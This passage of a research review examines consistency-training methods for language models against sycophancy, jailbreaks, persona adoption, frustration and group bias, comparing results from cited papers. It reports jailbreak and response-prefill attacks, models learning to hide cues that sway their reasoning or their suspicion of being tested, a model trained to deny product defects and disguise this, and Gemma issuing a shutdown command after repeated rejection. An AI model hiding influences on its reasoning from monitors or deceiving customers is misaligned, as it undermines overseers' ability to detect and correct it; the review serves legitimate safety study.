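Needless refusals increased less in the Gemma models. BCT cut the success rate of ClearHarm jailbreaks on Gemma 3 27B from 76.4% to 11.0%, while the share of harmless WildJailbreak prompts the model answered fell from 97.1% to 89.4% and its XSTest score did not change. ACT cut the jailbreak success rate from 54.4% to 16.9% on one Gemma 2 model and from 71.3% to 13.5% on the other, with no clear rise in needless refusals. It was much less effective on the Gemma 3 models, where 72.4% and 56.3% of the jailbreaks still worked.

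### Fresh and stale responses

Irpan and colleagues argue that training on a model's own current responses avoids two problems with fixed datasets. Specification staleness arises when a developer changes the rules for how a model should respond but the dataset still follows the old ones. Capability staleness arises when the dataset's responses come from an older, weaker model and training on them makes the new model worse.

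The argument about specifications rests largely on logic, as the researchers did not test a change of rules. In a blog post about their experiments, Irpan, Turner and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants refusals to be more straightforward. Other training must first teach the model to refuse clean prompts in the new style. The developer can then sample those refusals and use BCT to extend the style to jailbreaks, without anyone having to rewrite the responses.

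Their evidence on capability is mixed. Gemini's accuracy on MMLU fell from 90.3% to 66.4% after training on GPT-3.5's answers, compared with 89.1% after BCT. The 66.4% is close to the 67.9% that GPT-3.5 scored on a small sample of MMLU in Chua and colleagues' tests, so Gemini may have learned to answer like the weaker model. But Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 4B lost almost no accuracy after training on the same data.

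In the jailbreak experiments, Gemini did better on harmless prompts when trained on its predecessor's responses than on its own. Irpan and colleagues suggest that the predecessor may not have been weak enough for its responses to degrade Gemini. After jailbreak training, MMLU accuracy was lower with older responses than with fresh ones in all three models, by 1.6 points in both Gemma models and 0.5 in Gemini. The Gemini difference is within the margin of error. Even with its own fresh responses, Gemini scored 85.4%, well below the 90.3% reported before training in the sycophancy experiments.

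Training settings may explain part of the damage from stale data. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that models forget less when they train on responses they generate as they learn than when they imitate fixed ones. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute that imitating fixed responses is the main cause of forgetting. In one of their experiments, the model still trained on responses from another source, but a lower learning rate and smaller batches preserved nine points of performance on older tasks while lowering the score on the new task by about one point.

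This objection applies to Irpan and colleagues' results. They tried several learning rates and chose runs by a score that combined resistance to sycophancy with MMLU accuracy. The best run trained on GPT-3.5's answers still left Gemini worse on both measures than before training. A small enough learning rate would have left the model almost unchanged, so lower rates should have done less harm.

A model can still lose abilities when it is trained on its own responses. BCT also trains on fixed responses, which it records once at the start. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) found that this kind of training lowered one model's score on a set of maths problems by 28 points, and that scoring responses the model generates during training largely avoided such losses.

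### Different changes inside the model

BCT and ACT use the same pairs of prompts and had similar effects on sycophancy in the Gemma models, so they might be two ways of making the same change. Irpan and colleagues tested this by recording both losses while they trained Gemma 3 4B with each method. ACT brought the activations on the two prompts closer together but barely reduced the BCT loss. BCT reduced its own loss, but the activations moved further apart.

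This is possible because different activations can lead to the same answer. The two methods also produced different refusals in Gemini. After ACT, the model explained more and was more likely to stay in a role the user had assigned while withholding the harmful information.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison and again found that neither method reduced the other's loss much. The researchers also measured the average change that each method made to Gemma 3 4B's activations on 300 questions with a suggested wrong answer. On a scale from −1 to 1, the similarity between BCT's change and those made by ACT and two related methods was near zero in a middle layer and between −0.22 and −0.45 in a later one. However, BCT's and ACT's changes affected the answer through the same part of the model. When the researchers cancelled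 either change's effect on the residual stream at a middle layer, nearly all of its influence on the answer disappeared.

If the methods change the model differently, combining them might help. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini with both at once, 6.6% of jailbreaks worked on average across the two test sets, compared with 5.7% for BCT alone. The ACT loss had a very small weight, so BCT may have had most of the effect. Irpan and colleagues recommend BCT overall, partly because it doesn't need access to a model's activations.

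Gautam and colleagues' results would favour ACT, at least for sycophancy. Across five open models, biased reasoning on cues the models hadn't trained on fell to an average of 78% of its original level with BCT and 4% with ACT. But ACT helped much less on a separate test of sycophancy, where it reduced the rate only from 90% to 80% (50% would mean no bias).

BCT also failed to stop jailbreaks in their experiments, where the average jailbreak success rate on ClearHarm went from 35% to 36%. They trained only a small set of added parameters and used between 65 and 175 harmful requests per model for the jailbreak training, which may have been too little to reproduce the large effects seen in Gemini and Gemma.

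### When the clean answer is wrong

BCT and ACT both assume that the model behaves well on the clean prompt. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that if it doesn't, the same training could make the model consistently unsafe. For jailbreaks, they enforced the assumption by filtering out every request that the model had fulfilled when asked plainly. People still had to choose the clean prompts, design the wrappers and decide what counted as good behaviour.

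A similar filter for factual questions would be harder to build. A judge can usually recognise a refusal from the response alone, but checking an answer requires knowing the correct one, and BCT's main advantage is that it doesn't need correct answers. Chua and colleagues used GPT-3.5's step-by-step answers as targets without filtering them for correctness. These answers were right 91% of the time on the easiest training questions but 59% of the time on the hardest set.

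Training on such a target can teach the model to reject good advice. If GPT-3.5 had chosen 6 March for the question about Jane and the user had suggested 5 March, BCT would have trained the model to ignore the correct suggestion and repeat its mistake. In Chua and colleagues' experiment, the benefits outweighed this harm because the model's answers to clean prompts were right more often than its answers to prompts with a misleading cue.

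The assumption that the answer to a clean prompt is a good target is least safe when the model already shows the fault without a cue. Africa and Mani applied consistency training to models deliberately given various faults and found that it generally amplified sycophancy.

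## Experiments that match current responses or behaviour rates

With BCT's fixed targets, the model may memorise their wording instead of learning to disregard the cue. During training, it predicts each token from the earlier part of a recorded answer. In use, it continues from its own earlier tokens, which may already reflect the cue's influence. If the user favours oxygen, the model might begin its reply with "You're probably right, since". No recorded answer starts that way, so BCT never trains the model on how to continue from there. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) identifies this mismatch as one reason why safety training often weakens a model's reasoning, even when the fixed responses are the model's own.

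BCT may also teach the model to stop mentioning a cue that still sways it. The recorded answers never refer to the cue because the model wrote them without seeing it, so training on them makes a sentence such as "You said it was oxygen" less probable, whether the model goes on to agree or disagree. On-policy consistency training addresses the mismatch between recorded and current answers by training on responses the model writes as it learns. Rate matching compares only how often the model gives the suggested answer, so it doesn't discourage the model from mentioning the cue.

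### Scoring the model's own responses

The on-policy method of Han and colleagues starts with two identical copies of a model and freezes one of them. Each training step then has three parts:

1. The copy in training writes a response to the wrapped prompt.
2. The frozen copy receives the clean prompt and computes the probability it would have given to each token of that response. It writes nothing itself.
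3. Training adjusts the first copy to bring its probabilities closer to those of the frozen copy.

For the token yₜ, the difference between the copies is

δₜ = log p(yₜ | wrapped prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log p₀(yₜ | clean prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where p is the current model and p₀ the frozen copy. Training makes a token less probable if δ is positive and more probable if δ is negative. Suppose the response so far is "The main gas is", and the two copies give the next word the same probabilities as in the earlier gas example.

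| Next word | Current model, wrapped prompt | Frozen copy, clean prompt | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.92 |
| Nitrogen | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.56 |
| Carbon dioxide | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Argon | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

If the model generates "oxygen", training makes that word less probable in this position. The average of δ, weighted by the current model's probabilities, is the reverse KL divergence. It is 0.23 here and would be zero only if the two copies gave every word the same probability. *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (2026) describes the same signal in a method where the scoring copy has extra information instead of a clean prompt.

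BCT's loss corresponds to the forward KL divergence, which weights each response by the frozen copy's probability of giving it. The forward and reverse divergences are both zero when the model matches the frozen copy exactly. Otherwise, the forward version penalises the model most for neglecting responses that the frozen copy might give, while the reverse version penalises it most for giving responses that the frozen copy would almost never give. *PolicyAlign* (2026) uses the reverse version for safety training because preventing unsafe responses matters more than covering every acceptable one.

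Training still discourages the model from mentioning a cue when the scored responses are its own. The frozen copy hasn't seen the user's opinion, so it gives a very low probability to "You said it was oxygen". Han and colleagues' sycophancy measures cover only the final answers, so they don't show whether the models began to conceal cues. The trained gpt-oss-20b was still open about the cue in at least one response, where a user asked for an "unbiased opinion" on why a wrong answer was right. The model noted the request, observed that the answer was wrong and chose the correct one.

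### Sycophancy after on-policy training

Han and colleagues trained three models on 14,222 prompts in which a user suggested a wrong answer to an exam question. They compared their method with BCT, using one recorded answer per question, and tested both on 2,000 new questions. Each cell gives the percentage of prompts on which the model chose the suggested wrong answer, followed by the biased reasoning rate.

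| Model | Before training | BCT | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.5 / 10.3 | 12.9 / 6.6 | 8.6 / 2.5 |
| Nemotron 30B | 18.8 / 13.3 | 12.0 / 6.6 | 8.9 / 3.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10.9 / 5.6 | 8.7 / 3.3 | 6.7 / 1.2 |
| Average | 15.4 / 9.7 | 11.2 / 5.5 | 8.1 / 2.4 |

The fall from 15.4% to 8.1% understates the effect of on-policy training, because both rates include the 5.7% of cases in which the models would have chosen the same wrong answer without the suggestion. This 5.7-point difference separates the two averages in every column. Of the wrong answers caused by the suggestion, BCT removed 43% and on-policy training removed 75%. Accuracy on clean questions barely changed.

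Every suggestion in training and testing was wrong, so these results don't show whether the models would still accept a correct one. The on-policy method was also much slower. Its three sycophancy runs took about 48 hours in total, while six fixed-target runs took about two and a half hours, including target generation.

### Robustness to a trained attacker

To reduce jailbreaks, Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 harmful requests and tested them on 100 others. The two methods did about equally well against a fixed set of jailbreaks. Before training, 32% to 38% of the jailbreaks worked, and after training with either method, at most 4% did.

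A harder test used an attacker model trained separately against each version of each model. The attacker had up to 40 attempts at each of 83 harmful requests, and the table shows the share of requests where at least one attempt worked.

| Model | Before training | BCT | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 0% | 0% |

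The paper describes BCT's robustness inconsistently. According to the abstract, BCT models resisted 87% of attacks on average, but according to the introduction, 87% of attacks succeeded. The results section gives an average attack success rate of 5%, while the per-model results above imply 9.6%. On-policy training does better than BCT in every version, but its advantage looks far larger in the introduction than in the per-model results.

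The amount of training also differed greatly between the two methods. For Qwen3-4B, on-policy training went through the 100 requests 18 times and sampled eight responses per request on each pass, for a total of 14,400 responses. BCT went through 100 recorded responses five times. Some of the extra robustness may therefore come from more training. The near-zero rates also apply to only one kind of attacker, and with 83 requests, a true rate of about 4% could still produce a result of zero.

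### Losses on other tasks

BCT's perfect score on gpt-oss-20b has little value, because the training left the model unable to do most other tasks. The table gives scores on MATH-500 (maths problems), GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) and IFEval (following explicit instructions) before jailbreak training, after BCT and after on-policy training.

| Model | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
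|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2 / 87.6 / 88.6 | 40.9 / 39.4 / 43.4 | 84.3 / 45.3 / 68.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.8 / 57.4 / 59.2 | 57.1 / 16.7 / 37.9 | 84.1 / 76.9 / 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 90.6 / 6.8 / 88.4 | 62.6 / 3.5 / 57.6 | 74.1 / 10.2 / 62.1 |

On-policy training preserved most of gpt-oss-20b's abilities, but Qwen3-8B still lost about 22 points on maths and 19 on science. All three models also got worse at following instructions. The 28-point fall on MATH-500 reported in the paper's abstract doesn't match any of these results. It may come from the sycophancy experiments, where training on fixed targets lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on the three tests by between 15 and 35 points, and on-policy training lowered them by about seven at most.

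Han and colleagues attribute BCT's larger losses to its fixed targets, but their BCT runs for jailbreaks also used a learning rate ten times higher. Joshi and colleagues had found that a lower learning rate prevents much of the forgetting caused by fixed responses. Han and colleagues also don't describe mixing in ordinary instructions, as Chua and colleagues did to preserve other abilities. BCT might have done less damage with a lower learning rate and ordinary instructions in the training data.

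Another of their experiments gives more support to the on-policy explanation. They trained models to volunteer safety warnings, such as the choking risk when a user asks for a toddler's snack with whole cherry tomatoes. Here the frozen copy received the user's question with the relevant safety fact added, and the model in training received the question alone. For two of the three models, the on-policy runs had the higher learning rate, again by a factor of ten, but did not clearly reduce ability more than fine-tuning on fixed responses did. On safety topics absent from training, on-policy training produced better warnings in two models and equally good ones in the third. However, it made Llama 3.1 8B somewhat more likely to refuse harmless questions.

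### Matching how often a model follows a cue

Rate matching, the method of Imran and colleagues, puts no direct pressure on what a response says about the cue. A classifier T checks each response for one chosen property and returns 1 if the response has it and 0 if it doesn't. In their experiments, T is 1 if the final answer is the one the cue favours. The training program samples N responses to a prompt x and calculates the rate

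pₓ = (T₁ + T₂ + … + T_N) / N.

The rate on the clean prompt is the reference rate, p_ref. Each response to the wrapped prompt then receives the reward

−(pₓ − p_ref)(T − pₓ).

Suppose the model chooses the favoured answer in 40% of its responses to the wrapped prompt and 5% of its responses to the clean one. A response that follows the cue receives −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that doesn't receives −0.35 × (−0.4) = +0.14. Reinforcement learning makes responses with higher rewards more probable, so the 40% falls. The rewards change as it does, assuming the reference rate stays at 5%:

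| Rate on the wrapped prompt | Reward for following the cue | Reward for not following it |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.21 | +0.14 |
| 10% | −0.045 | +0.005 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | +0.029 | −0.0006 |

In the last row, the model chooses the favoured answer less often than it would without the cue, and the reward raises the rate again. The method therefore doesn't teach the model to avoid whatever the user suggests.

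Rate matching also doesn't need a clean prompt. A trainer could use the average or lowest rate across several versions as the reference, which would suit reordered options or signs of a test spread throughout a scenario. But estimating the rates takes many responses. Imran and colleagues sampled 128 responses for each of two prompts per question, so their 64 training questions required 16,384 responses. BCT used only 4,096 training examples, half of them ordinary instructions. But it needed at least 2,000 questions to have a significant effect, so rate matching is better suited to cases where questions are scarce but computation is plentiful.

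### Swayed answers that don't mention the cue

Imran and colleagues trained both methods on one cue, a misleading argument, and tested them with six cues on very difficult questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They measured how often adding a cue switched the model's answer to the favoured one. Among those switched answers, they then counted the responses containing any text that would make no sense without the cue. These are the changes from the original models:

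| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B, BCT | Llama 3.1 8B, rate matching | gpt-oss-20b, BCT | gpt-oss-20b, rate matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches, trained cue | Larger fall | Smaller fall | Larger fall | Smaller fall |
| Switches, average of other cues | Fall | Similar fall | No clear change | Fall |
| Mentions, trained cue | Fall | No clear fall | Fall | Fall |
| Mentions, average of other cues | Fall | No clear fall | Fall | Rise |

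BCT failed on new cues in gpt-oss-20b mainly because of one cue, a wrong answer planted as the model's own earlier reply. BCT made the model more likely to stick with that answer.

Each method also had a control model trained on two copies of the clean prompt. The BCT control mentioned cues about as often as the original model, so the fall in mentions came from pairing clean answers with wrapped prompts, not from fine-tuning in general.

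This fall could also have happened without any concealment. The researchers sampled one response to each prompt, so some answers switched by chance, and in those cases there was no influence to mention. If training reduces the cue's influence but not the number of chance switches, the share of switched answers that mention the cue can fall. For example, suppose a cue changes 20 answers, 16 of which mention it, and chance changes five more, none of which mention it. The share is 16 out of 25, or 64%. If training halves the number of answers the cue changes, and 80% of those still mention it, the share falls to 8 out of 15, or 53%.

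This may explain some, but probably not all, of BCT's effect. On the untrained cues, BCT reduced mentions in gpt-oss-20b without reducing the average number of switches. In Llama, rate matching reduced switches by a similar amount without clearly reducing mentions.

Rate matching can still discourage a model from mentioning a cue if responses that mention it are more likely to follow it. In the example with rates of 40% and 5%, 40 of every 100 responses follow the cue. If half of those responses and half of the other 60 mention it, the rewards for responses with a mention add up to 20 × (−0.21) + 30 × 0.14 = 0. If 30 of the responses that follow the cue mention it, but only ten of the others do, the total is −4.9. Mentions then become less probable even though the classifier doesn't detect them. This might be why rate matching reduced gpt-oss-20b's mentions of the trained cue. Rate matching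 on two cues at once also reduced mentions somewhat, though much less than BCT did.

### What this means for reading a model's reasoning

Developers read models' step-by-step reasoning partly to find bad influences on their answers. If training reduces those influences but also hides them, a developer may end up missing more of them. Suppose a cue sways 30 of a model's answers and the reasoning mentions it in 60% of those cases:

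| | Swayed answers | Cue mentioned | Cue not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| After training, equally open | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| After training, less open | 20 | 4 | 16 |

In the last row, the model makes fewer mistakes than before, but a reader who looks for mentions of the cue would miss more of them. So a fall in the number of swayed answers doesn't by itself show that the model is easier to supervise. The figures from Imran and colleagues probably overstate what a reader would catch, because they include indirect references that a reader who didn't know about the cue might not recognise.

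The problem would be especially serious if a developer used BCT to make a model act the same whether or not it suspects a test. When a model mentions that it may be in a test, researchers can tell that its behaviour could be unrepresentative. BCT would train the model to leave out this warning, but might not stop the suspicion from affecting its behaviour.

Other training can also change how often a model follows cues without making it more likely to acknowledge them. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested OLMo 3, an open model, after successive stages of its training. The model followed hints most often after supervised fine-tuning and less often after each later stage. But preference training with DPO made it more likely to present a hinted answer as the result of its own reasoning, and the final stage, reinforcement learning, didn't significantly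 change this.

Training can also reverse concealment. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) started with a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to deny product defects to customers and to disguise this strategy in its reasoning. After further training to make its reasoning easier to monitor, the model denied defects in 24.5% of test cases, and a monitor caught 93.1% of the responses that were still deceptive. Imran and colleagues suggest that a trainer using rate matching could similarly reward the model for mentioning cues.

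### Constant answers and correct suggestions

In a later comparison, *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), Gupta, Zhang and Jin found that rate matching had the most general effect on new cues but also had a weakness. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with BCT, ACT, rate matching and a fourth method on the same 1,213 questions. Each training prompt began with a suggested answer, and the models replied with only a letter, without reasoning. The table shows how much training reduced the share of Llama's correct answers that a misleading cue overturned.

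| Method | Trained cue | Average of five other cues |
|---|---|---|
| BCT | 20 points | 0 points |
| ACT | 32 points | 10 points |
| Rate matching | 51 points | 23 points |

On Gemma, however, the early rate-matching runs collapsed to a constant answer at every learning rate the researchers had tested by then. This can happen because the program remeasures the reference rate on the current model during training, and a model that always answers D chooses the suggested answer equally often with and without the cue. Even the version that Gupta and colleagues kept answered D to 54% of the clean questions. After they adjusted for this preference, rate matching did about as well as BCT on cues Gemma hadn't been trained on.

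Imran and colleagues described an optional reward that keeps the clean rate near its starting value but didn't use it, arguing that the rate was unlikely to drift in their experiments. Their models' accuracy on clean prompts showed no sign of collapse. The Gemma runs suggest that trainers should at least check whether a model increasingly favours one letter.

In training, the cue came first. On Llama, when a misleading cue came just after the answer options instead, rate matching removed 23 percentage points less of its effect, and BCT and ACT removed more than 80 points less.

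None of the four methods taught the models when a suggestion was worth following. Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model answered wrongly without a suggestion, then suggested either the correct answer or another wrong one. Training reduced the influence of both suggestions by about the same amount. This follows from the training objectives, each of which is lowest when a suggestion has no effect, whether or not it is correct.

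A trainer who knows the correct answers can avoid this loss. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) used reinforcement learning with cues that pointed to right and wrong answers equally often, and penalised the model for following a cue to a wrong answer. The trained model was better at resisting misleading cues and still performed well when the cue was right.

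## Experiments on persona, conversation history and political side

A model's answer shouldn't depend on the order of the options, but sometimes it should depend on who is asking. If a child and a doctor both ask how much paracetamol is dangerous, giving them the same answer would fail one of them, because the doctor may need doses by body weight, while the child needs a short warning and advice to find an adult.

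A persona that the model adopts is different from the user's identity. It may change the model's style but shouldn't make the model less safe, as some personas did in Park and colleagues' tests.

### When identity should matter

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 count it as a fault when a model treats groups differently. But some questions require a model to distinguish between groups. For example, the US military draft applies only to men, and a synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to Reform Jews.

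Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions. Half the questions in each set call for treating two groups differently, and half call for treating them the same. The first score is the share of different-treatment questions on which the model makes the right distinction. The second score falls when the model makes unjustified distinctions. A model that always answers "both the same" scores zero on the first measure, even if it looks fair on older tests. Some existing methods for reducing bias made models worse at recognising real differences.

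Four of the sets concern facts, such as the law. The other four concern questions of value on which people can reasonably disagree, such as who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party. A trainer who wants invariance to identity has to make the same judgements about each prompt.

### Personas that the model adopts

Harmless facts about a person can lead a model to answer as that person. Gautam and colleagues tested this with 44 personas, 24 of them harmful historical figures or fictional villains and 20 of them benign figures such as Marie Curie. Before each question, they gave the model up to 32 facts about a figure, such as birthplace, diet and hobbies. They asked the model its name, what it was known for, and two questions about power, one of which was a choice between absolute power and the lives of 100 strangers. A judge model recorded whether the model answered as the figure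 and rated its answers about power from 0 (unsafe) to 100 (safe).

The experiments compared BCT, which trains on the model's clean answers, and ACT, which matches the model's activations, with two new methods that match other quantities inside the model. Each transformer layer has an attention step followed by a small network called an MLP, which processes each token separately.

MLP consistency training (MLPCT) matches the activations inside the MLP on the tokens that the clean and wrapped prompts share. For each token and layer, the loss is

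1 − cos(h_wrapped, h_clean),

where h is the list of activations and cos measures whether two lists point in the same direction. The lists (2, 1) and (4, 2) have a loss of zero, although ACT's squared difference would be 5. Training adjusts only the attention weights, so the model has to change what information reaches the MLP.

Attention consistency training (AttCT) matches how much each token draws on the others. These attention weights add up to 1, so the method can treat them as probabilities. If a and b are the weights on the two prompts and m is their average, the loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

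½ KL(a ‖ m) + ½ KL(b ‖ m).

For example, suppose a token gives attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2 to two earlier tokens in the clean prompt, and 0.4 and 0.6 in the wrapped one. The loss is 0.086. Like ACT, both MLPCT and AttCT take their reference from the model's original parameters. On sycophancy cues absent from training, MLPCT reduced biased reasoning to 19% of its original level and AttCT reduced it to 2%. Both did far better than BCT, and AttCT roughly matched ACT.

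For the persona experiment, Gautam and colleagues trained on facts about one figure, Adolf Hitler. They used 200 prompts that combined these facts with a question, and paired each prompt with the model's own answer to the question alone. They also added 200 ordinary instructions. The table shows the results with 32 facts.

| Training | Harmful personas adopted | Safety score, harmful | Benign personas adopted | Safety score, benign |
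|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 11 | 97% | 90 |
| BCT | 0% | 100 | 0% | 100 |
| MLPCT | 0% | 100 | 0% | 60 |
| AttCT | 49% | 49 | 52% | 98 |
| ACT | 39% | 69 | 49% | 96 |

BCT and MLPCT stopped the model from adopting any persona, including the 43 it hadn't been trained on. BCT had the same effect when the training facts were about Gandhi, so the model had learned not to adopt a persona from such facts, even a harmless one. This could be a drawback if a teacher wants the model to speak as Marie Curie, but the experiment didn't test whether it would still adopt a persona on request.

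MLPCT did more obvious damage, lowering the safety score for benign personas from 90 to 60. It scored exactly 60 for every benign persona and exactly 100 for every harmful one. A model that ignored the facts would answer the same way in both cases, so either the facts still affected the model or the persona affected the judge's ratings. AttCT and ACT kept the benign scores high but left around half of the personas in place.

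The perfect scores for BCT probably overstate how well it generalises, because all four test questions were among the 19 used in training, although the personas were mostly new. Some details of the experiment are unclear. The paper names Gemma 3 27B in one place and Gemma 2 27B in another, and it describes drawing 32 different facts from sets of 16.

### Repeated rejection

A conversation can also change a model's behaviour gradually. Gautam and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B a request or a puzzle and rejected its answer 20 times with neutral messages such as "I don't think that's right, try again", whether or not the answer was right. A judge model scored the frustration in each response from 0 to 10. The responses became more hopeless as the conversation went on. In some conversations, the system prompt offered a command that would shut the model down, and the model often issued it. It never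 did so in a control experiment where the user didn't reject its answers.

Changing the conversation did little to reduce the model's frustration for long. In an online account of the work, Shah reports rewriting the model's earlier responses to make them calm, but frustration returned within five to seven more turns. Wording the rejections more encouragingly cut shutdowns on the puzzles about fourfold, but in conversations that reached turn 20, the responses were more frustrated than with neutral rejections.

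The researchers then used BCT on 1,868 conversations that had led to a frustrated response. The target was the model's answer to the original request alone, sometimes after another model had adjusted its tone. The table shows how many responses scored at least 5 for frustration at turn 20, and how many conversations ended in shutdown.

| Training | Frustrated, everyday requests | Frustrated, puzzles | Shutdown, everyday requests | Shutdown, puzzles |
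|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4% | 89.3% | 42% | 47% |
| Ordinary instructions | 78.4% | 46.7% | 18% | 9% |
| BCT | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| ACT | 89.6% | 86.7% | 45% | 39% |
| AttCT | 84.8% | 90.7% | 37% | 43% |
| MLPCT | 88.8% | 94.7% | 32% | 36% |

BCT almost eliminated expressed frustration, while the three activation methods increased it. On the puzzles, the average score over the whole conversation fell from 4.5 to 0.5 with BCT and rose to between 5.3 and 6.1 with the activation methods. The shutdown rate fell in five of the six cases with the activation methods, although the paper says they matched or exceeded the original rate.

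The activation methods probably failed because the clean prompt contains only the original request, so it has no activations to match those on the 20 turns of answers and rejections. BCT avoids this problem because it needs only a target response.

Calm persistence is a poor response to rejection if the model's first answer was wrong, and the same training could teach it to repeat the mistake politely. Gautam and colleagues don't report whether the trained model still corrected real errors when a user pointed them out.

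### Faults tied to a training prompt

Fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data, such as dangerous advice about extreme sports, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. Inoculation prompting is meant to limit this by adding a system prompt during training that describes the bad behaviour. The model then tends to misbehave only when given that prompt. When the prompt was restored, three models trained on the sports data misbehaved in 29% to 40% of responses to general questions.

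BCT is well suited to this problem because the model already behaves well without the system prompt. Gautam and colleagues sampled 200 of the model's responses without the prompt, then trained it to give the same responses with the prompt. Misbehaviour fell by 96% to 100%, whereas further training on 200 ordinary instructions reduced it only partly. After BCT, reworded and indirect versions of the prompt caused misbehaviour at most 4% of the time. But for models trained on bad medical or financial advice, a general instruction to be malicious still had a noticeable effect.

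BCT also stopped attacks in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's response. Before training, these attacks raised compliance with harmful requests by 52 percentage points in one model and 36 in another, but afterwards they didn't raise it in either. The activation methods had almost no training signal for these attacks, because a token's activations don't depend on later tokens, so words added after the prompt don't change the activations on the prompt itself. The BCT version used here also trained directly on some refusals, so consistency training may not explain all of the improvement.

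### Transfer between faults

Gautam and colleagues next tested whether training against one fault affects others in Gemma 3 27B, and some of the benefits were large. BCT on jailbreaks reduced biased reasoning to 42% of its original level and lowered the frustration score on puzzles from 4.5 to 0.8. Strangely, it didn't reduce jailbreaks, which succeeded 49% of the time before training and 51% afterwards. Training on ordinary instructions also lowered the frustration score, to 3.2, so some of the transfer may come from fine-tuning in general.

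Training against one fault can also make another worse. MLPCT on sycophancy raised the frustration score to 5.9. BCT on repeated rejection made the model more likely to follow a misleading argument, increasing that cue's effect by 14 percentage points. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to engage politely with alternative views instead of challenging them.

Their main example of harmful transfer is probably a mistake. According to the main text, BCT on repeated rejection raised the success rate of jailbreaks from 49% to 87%, and in an online summary Gautam, Shah and colleagues repeat the claim that it weakened refusals. However, a table in the paper's appendix gives the same two figures as the rate at which the model refused, which would be a large improvement. Shah's account agrees with the appendix. Ordinary instructions raised the refusal rate to 65%, so BCT would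 account for the remaining 22 points.

The effect on personas is also uncertain. In a test with five harmful figures, the same training raised the average safety score from 52.6 to 62.5 when the facts came before the question. When the facts came after the question, the paper reports that the score fell from 77.8 to 48.0, but Shah reports no significant change.

### Swapping words for groups

Swapping male and female words and leaving the text unchanged together form a group of two transformations. Researchers used the swap to augment training data well before current language models. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018) describes using both original texts and gender-swapped copies to train systems that work out who a pronoun refers to. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) calls this counterfactual data augmentation and assumes that the correct answer stays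 the same after a proper swap.

Even in this simple group, a program needs grammar to change "her" to the right masculine pronoun, because it can correspond to either "his" or "him". *It's All in the Name* (2019) describes a version of swapping that uses grammar and leaves pronouns unchanged when they refer to a named person, such as Queen Elizabeth. Other swaps are grammatical but change the facts, as when "she gave birth" becomes "he gave birth", an example from *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019). A two-way swap also leaves out singular "they", which *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation* (2023) added to its training data.

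Basu, Sattigeri and colleagues (2022), in *Equi-Tuning*, used the group to change a model's outputs directly. They define a model as fair if

P(gX₂ | gX₁) = P(X₂ | X₁),

where X₁ is the start of a text, X₂ is its continuation and g is the swap. "Dad" after "he is a" must therefore be as probable as "mom" after "she is a". Any model M can satisfy an equation of this kind by using its orbit average, with each output swapped back first:

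M_G(x) = (1/|G|) Σ g⁻¹M(gx),

where |G| is the number of transformations. This average is as close as possible to the original outputs, measured by squared distance, while being exactly equivariant.

Suppose a model gives "nurse" a probability of 0.01 after "The man worked as a" and 0.05 after "The woman worked as a". If the averaging applies to probabilities, both become 0.03. The method enforces this symmetry even where it is incorrect, so it would also make "gave birth" equally probable after "he" and "she".

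The gain can be large when the symmetry is correct. Basu and colleagues tested a small network that had learned commands such as "run twice" but had seen "jump" only by itself. It got 0% of new commands with "jump" right, and 98% after they built in a swap of "run" and "jump" and trained it a little further.

They also applied the averaging to GPT-2, an early language model, without further training. A classifier that rates how positively a text describes a person then found smaller differences between groups. The small remaining differences came from the classifier. With the same random seed, the model's texts for two groups were identical except for the swapped group words, yet the classifier sometimes rated a sentence differently when "gay" replaced "straight". Judge models can have similar biases, which matters when their scores are used as rewards.

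In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that a reward model used for training gave the same response a higher score when the prompt described someone white or male. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved overall response quality but widened the differences between groups.

To reduce these differences without making the model ignore identity, they used language models to build about 2,500 pairs of prompts from four public text collections. The prompts in each pair differed only in race or gender, and each pair had a label for whether that difference should affect the response. They trained for consistency only on pairs where it should not. Their most developed method compares the average scores of responses to the two prompts, so it doesn't penalise harmless differences in wording.

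Scores for different prompts may not share a scale, so the method compares both sets of responses under the same prompt. Suppose the responses to a woman's question score 6 on average. The program takes the responses to a man who asked the same thing, swaps the gendered words, and scores them under the woman's prompt. If they average 7, the model gave the man better answers, and it is trained to close the gap. The program then repeats the comparison under the man's prompt. Demir and colleagues report that their methods reduced differences between groups and preserved quality, and that the models still adapted when identity was relevant.

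### Equal treatment of political sides

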